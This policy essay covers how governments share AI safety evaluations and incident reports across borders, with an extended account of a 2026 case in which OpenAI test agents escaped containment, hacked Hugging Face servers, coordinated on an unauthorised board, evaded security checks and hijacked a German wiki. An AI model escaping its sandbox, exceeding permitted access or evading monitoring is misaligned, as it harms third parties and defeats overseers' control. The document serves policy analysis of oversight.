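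The agreement shows that China will let foreign officials read sensitive records on its territory if the consequences of refusing are serious enough. Its three terms would also suit an AI evaluator, who needs to choose what to examine, see it in full and question the people responsible.

The United States has less leverage over Chinese AI developers, though. Chinese companies listed in New York wanted American investors' money, and Congress could cut them off from it. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and plans to list in Shanghai, so the threat of removal from New York doesn't affect it. The United States could forbid American companies to use Chinese models, but a developer that gives its weights away would lose less from such a ban than a listed company would from losing its shareholders.

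AI records are also more dangerous to share than audit papers, because an inspector who keeps a closed model's weights has the product itself. Auditors have long worked to detailed written standards, but governments have no comparable agreement on what makes a model safe. China would probably ask for the same access to Anthropic and OpenAI. That demand hardly arose over auditing because so few American companies list in China.

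### Testing without moving the data

**Testing inside the country** is the remedy best supported by the audit agreement. Foreign evaluators could examine training records in Beijing or San Francisco and leave with only their findings. This satisfies a localization rule, but not necessarily a blocking rule, because notes and scores are also data. The PCAOB needed a specific term that let it keep information. The inspection would be nearly worthless if the host government could edit the findings before they left the country. The host country's own institute could run the test instead, which is cheaper and less intrusive, but the foreign government would have to trust that institute.

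**Secure remote access** would let an evaluator abroad query a model, or search its records, on servers that the developer controls. It works fairly well for closed models when the questions aren't secret. It helps less with personal data, because viewing European data from abroad can count as a transfer, and the EDPB reads Article 48 as covering every way of making personal data accessible to a foreign authority. Remote access to transcripts therefore needs the same legal grounds as sending a copy. The developer could remove the personal details first, but an evaluator looking for privacy leaks may need them.

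Remote access also leaves the developer in control of the machine. The developer could record the test questions, or connect the evaluator to a more cautious version of the model than the one customers get. Special hardware can prove which software a server is running and keep the questions hidden from the server's owner, but both sides would have to trust the hardware's maker, which today would most likely be an American company.

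Sharing methods avoids most of these legal problems, because a description of a test contains no personal data. Members of the network, now known as NAAIMES, completed their first guidance of this kind in July 2026. *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026) covers automated tests of language models, including how to define a test's aims and choose a suitable test. It also covers settings, scoring and record-keeping, so that two institutes can tell whether a difference in results comes from the model or from the test. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous material, such as questions about weapons.

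This may be enough for open-weight models. An institute in Singapore and one in Beijing could download the same file, compare digital fingerprints to confirm that their copies are identical, and run the same questions without exchanging any user data. If their scores differed, they could compare settings to find out why. The Beijing institute could do its part without China joining the network, since the guidance is public.

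Shared methods help less with closed models, which an institute can test only on the developer's terms. The methods also can't show whether a developer trained its model on the published questions, and checking that still requires access to the training records.

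## Sharing reports of AI incidents across borders

Safety tests miss some problems, so governments also want to know when an AI system has caused harm or nearly done so. The company that knows most about an incident may be in one country and the people affected in another. Privacy law can keep some details from crossing the border, but so far the bigger obstacle is that companies seldom have to report much to anyone.

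### What counts as an incident and what a report needs

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (OECD, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health or rights, critical infrastructure, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for both, so the term includes near misses.

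A useful incident report lets others judge how serious the event was and whether it could happen to them. The table lists the information such a report needs and shows which details the law may protect.

| Item | What it helps explain | Personal data | Trade secret | State secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and instructions | Whether the task pushed the model toward the harm | If a user wrote them | Often, for a company's own tests | If they come from a classified test |
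| Logs of the model's actions | What happened, and how soon staff noticed | Often, such as names and account details | Often | If a government system was involved |
| People and organisations affected | Who needs a warning | Yes, for individuals | Sometimes | If the victim is, say, an intelligence agency |
| Model version and safeguards | Whether the public can use the same model | No | Yes, if unreleased | Rarely |
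| Security flaws used | Who else is vulnerable | Rarely | Often | Sometimes, since governments keep some flaws to themselves |

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires far less than this. A developer has to report the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. None of that requires personal data, so no transfer condition would stop the report from going abroad. But a foreign government might not be able to tell from the report whether its own hospitals have the same security flaw.

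### Who must report, and to whom

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Sharing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days | National authority | With countries that have a confidentiality agreement |
| EU, largest general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Same |
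| California | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | No provision for foreign governments |
| New York (from January 2027) | Almost the same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | A new office in the financial regulator; for the 24-hour notice, police or a safety agency | Other government agencies; unclear for foreign ones |
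| China | A cybersecurity incident above a set severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Sector regulator and police, or the provincial internet regulator | No procedure; blocking rules apply |

Only three of these duties were in force in early December 2026. The EU's duty for high-risk systems was due to start that August, but an amending law postponed it. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, it will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Some older guidance still gives the original date. New York's law starts on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

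The EU's incident-reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The law doesn't specify how many days developers have to report, but a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

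California's trigger for reporting is very narrow. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a loss of control, or harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

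California's reporting duty also applies only to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer, so California's law encourages but does not require reports about them. The EU presumes that models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations belong in its strictest class, so its duty covers models that California's does not. South Korea's A.X K1 falls below both thresholds, as most national models probably do.

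China's reporting measures took effect on 1 November 2025 and cover cybersecurity incidents in general. They would apply to a leak of more than a million people's personal information, but probably not to a chatbot that gave a patient dangerous advice, since no system failed or leaked data. Rules from 2021 also forbid giving details of an unpublished security flaw to anyone overseas except the maker of the affected product. A Chinese developer whose model found such a flaw could therefore warn the American company that made the affected software, but not the American government.

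### The OECD's form and its news monitor

The OECD has tried to make incident reports from different countries comparable. Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* describes a form with 29 criteria that any government can adopt and adapt to its own law. If Brazil and Japan recorded the same kinds of harm in the same way, they could compare totals or spot a pattern without exchanging the underlying chat logs. But companies are not required to fill in the form, nor are governments required to pass it on.

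The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers news articles instead of company records. Software groups the articles by event, writes a summary and classifies the harm. Because the articles are already public, the OECD doesn't need anyone's permission to send records across a border.

The entries give little detail, though. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, has a three-sentence summary. It names GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved and reports that no customer data was stolen. It does not mention when OpenAI first saw warning signs, which became public only in August, or that an unreleased model did most of the hacking.

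The monitor can also blur differences between models. OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* describes research that appears to be the Oversight Board's. Its summary lists OpenAI among companies whose models often refuse to criticise authoritarian leaders but readily criticise democratic ones. In the Board's tests, however, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused almost equally often for authoritarian and democratic places. The monitor classed the findings as an incident that violated human rights, so its totals mix research findings with events such as break-ins. The monitor is useful for noticing that something happened, but I wouldn't use its totals to measure how often AI causes harm in each country.

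### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had reduced their safeguards and meant to keep them off the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway, and some looked for answers to the test on other companies' systems. The main target was Hugging Face, the American company whose site hosts open-weight models.

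The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged messages on a board OpenAI had not authorised.

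OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the main dates:

- **26 May:** an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed such access in late May.
- **10–13 July:** agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed an attack without knowing who was behind it.
- **19–20 July:** a security alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and it connected them to the attack.
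- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed its role.
- **26 August:** OpenAI published a technical report.

OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out a separate inquiry, working at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. That is reassuring about the published text, but OpenAI had invited METR, and a regulator in another country could not count on the same access.

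It isn't clear that any American law required OpenAI to report the break-in. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that only the fourth kind of incident in California's law could apply. In July it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had just used every means available. The August findings make deception more plausible, because METR and Redwood found that agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. The last condition, a materially higher catastrophic risk, is still harder to meet, since nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

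European law is just as uncertain. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the case probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules because the act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The model that did most of the hacking was for internal research only. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the act uses that phrase for planned trials, and OpenAI had not planned to test anything on Hugging Face. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market, the Commission may have a better case over that model, whose agents copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

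### What each authority could receive

California had an interest because OpenAI is based in San Francisco. The state's emergency office could accept a report whether or not the law required one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the state may pass these reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, and that they are exempt from public records requests. The law doesn't mention the European Commission or any other foreign authority.

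Federal agencies had an interest in both the crime and the new hacking ability, and OpenAI could choose what to tell them. Other states used their ordinary legal powers. Fifteen told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena.

The European Commission, which regulates the models OpenAI offers in Europe, wanted to know whether the agents had affected any European organisations. National privacy regulators would also have had an interest if the agents had exposed Europeans' personal data. The GDPR generally requires the company responsible for exposed data to notify a regulator within 72 hours, unless the exposure is unlikely to put people at risk.

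OpenAI told the Commission about the incident before the public knew. On 31 July, Reuters quoted an official who said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission "bilaterally" (Foo, 2026). Anthropic had just disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three organisations during tests. On 1 September, the Commission announced information requests to more than 30 AI companies.

According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office later decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The AI Office's first requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also asked for more detail on the breaches. It was still assessing the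 replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could open that month or in January, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

Secrecy was a larger obstacle than data law. The GDPR's transfer conditions restrict personal data leaving Europe, but most of the records in this case were in the United States and had to go the other way. Software agents had written most of the messages, so the records contained less personal data than ordinary chat logs would. American export controls on hacking technology make exceptions for disclosing security flaws and responding to cyberattacks. Outsiders were limited mostly because OpenAI could choose what to hand over, and reporting laws either didn't clearly apply or required very little.

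Governments also withheld some information. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes an earlier case in which OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language website for two months and made about 18,000 posts. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI did file a European report on this case but would not say when it had received the report, so nobody outside could tell whether OpenAI had met its duty to report without undue delay.

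Data law would matter more if, for example, an American chatbot gave dangerous advice to patients in Lyon and a French hospital held the conversations. The useful evidence would be medical records, and an American agency's request for them would be subject to both the transfer conditions and the GDPR's rule on foreign official requests. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators, but only if they have a confidentiality agreement, and the patients' data would still need protection under the GDPR.

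### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported. Very little is publicly known about the channel. The announcement did not specify which incidents the governments would report, how quickly they would do so, or whether companies would have to supply records.

The US and Chinese governments agreed to start a dialogue when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May. Their previous official talks on AI took place in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

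Proposals written before the announcement suggest what the channel could do. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren model their proposal on an agreement under which American and Chinese military officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such arrangements last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some practical value. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the talks to stick to technical problems such as cyberattacks and leave out export controls.

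A channel could be valuable even if it carried almost no data. Hugging Face announced the attack five days before OpenAI publicly admitted that its agents were responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Beijing might have spent those days wondering whether the American military was behind it. A short message explaining that a company's test had gone wrong could calm such a crisis, even without logs. Beijing would need some reason to believe the message, though, and detailed evidence would help.

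A channel between governments could also get around China's blocking rules in some cases, because the Chinese authorities can approve a disclosure that a company may not make on its own. The receiving government would still have to understand the reports. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that if neither side has agencies able to evaluate models and follow up, an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

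### What aviation does differently

Aviation has had to solve a similar problem, since a plane built in one country and flown by an airline from another may crash in a third. Under international rules, the country where the accident happens normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built may each send a representative, as may the operator's home country. The investigators' job is to prevent another accident, and they leave blame to others. In the United States, courts may not admit the accident board's final report as evidence in a suit for damages, but they may admit its investigators' factual records.

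Accident reports identify the airline and the aircraft, but people who report near misses get more protection. American pilots can report them to a programme run by NASA, which removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator has promised not to use these reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

Cybersecurity has comparable arrangements. A 2015 American law protected companies from lawsuits for sharing information about threats, provided they first removed personal information unrelated to the threat. It also limited how regulators could use what companies shared. Congress let these protections lapse for about six weeks in late 2025.

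The nearest equivalent among AI developers is an agreement between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers security flaws, threats to models and dangerous capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how companies use the agreement are unclear.

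Removing names from incident reports would work less well for AI than for aviation, because there are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. A report about hundreds of agents escaping from an unreleased model would point to one of three or four companies. New York plans to publish anonymised and combined figures from 2028, which may conceal the companies' identities but will also leave out most of what engineers could learn.

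Protection from lawsuits is also harder to justify when a company may have ignored warnings. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff decided the tests could continue. Companies will probably write less frank reports if they expect frank ones to lead to a subpoena. Darden School of Business' *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) quotes a similar worry that badly designed rules could discourage voluntary reporting. But full immunity would leave victims such as Hugging Face with no remedy. Aviation's compromise seems better, because it keeps the safety investigators' conclusions out of court but lets victims use the underlying facts to prove their case.

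A protected reporting system could help most with near misses. OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission about six weeks before they attacked anyone outside the company. No law in force clearly required OpenAI to tell a regulator at that point, because the agents had not yet done serious harm. But a confidential report, with the company's name and the exact method removed, could have prompted developers in other countries to check whether their own test systems were cut off from the internet.
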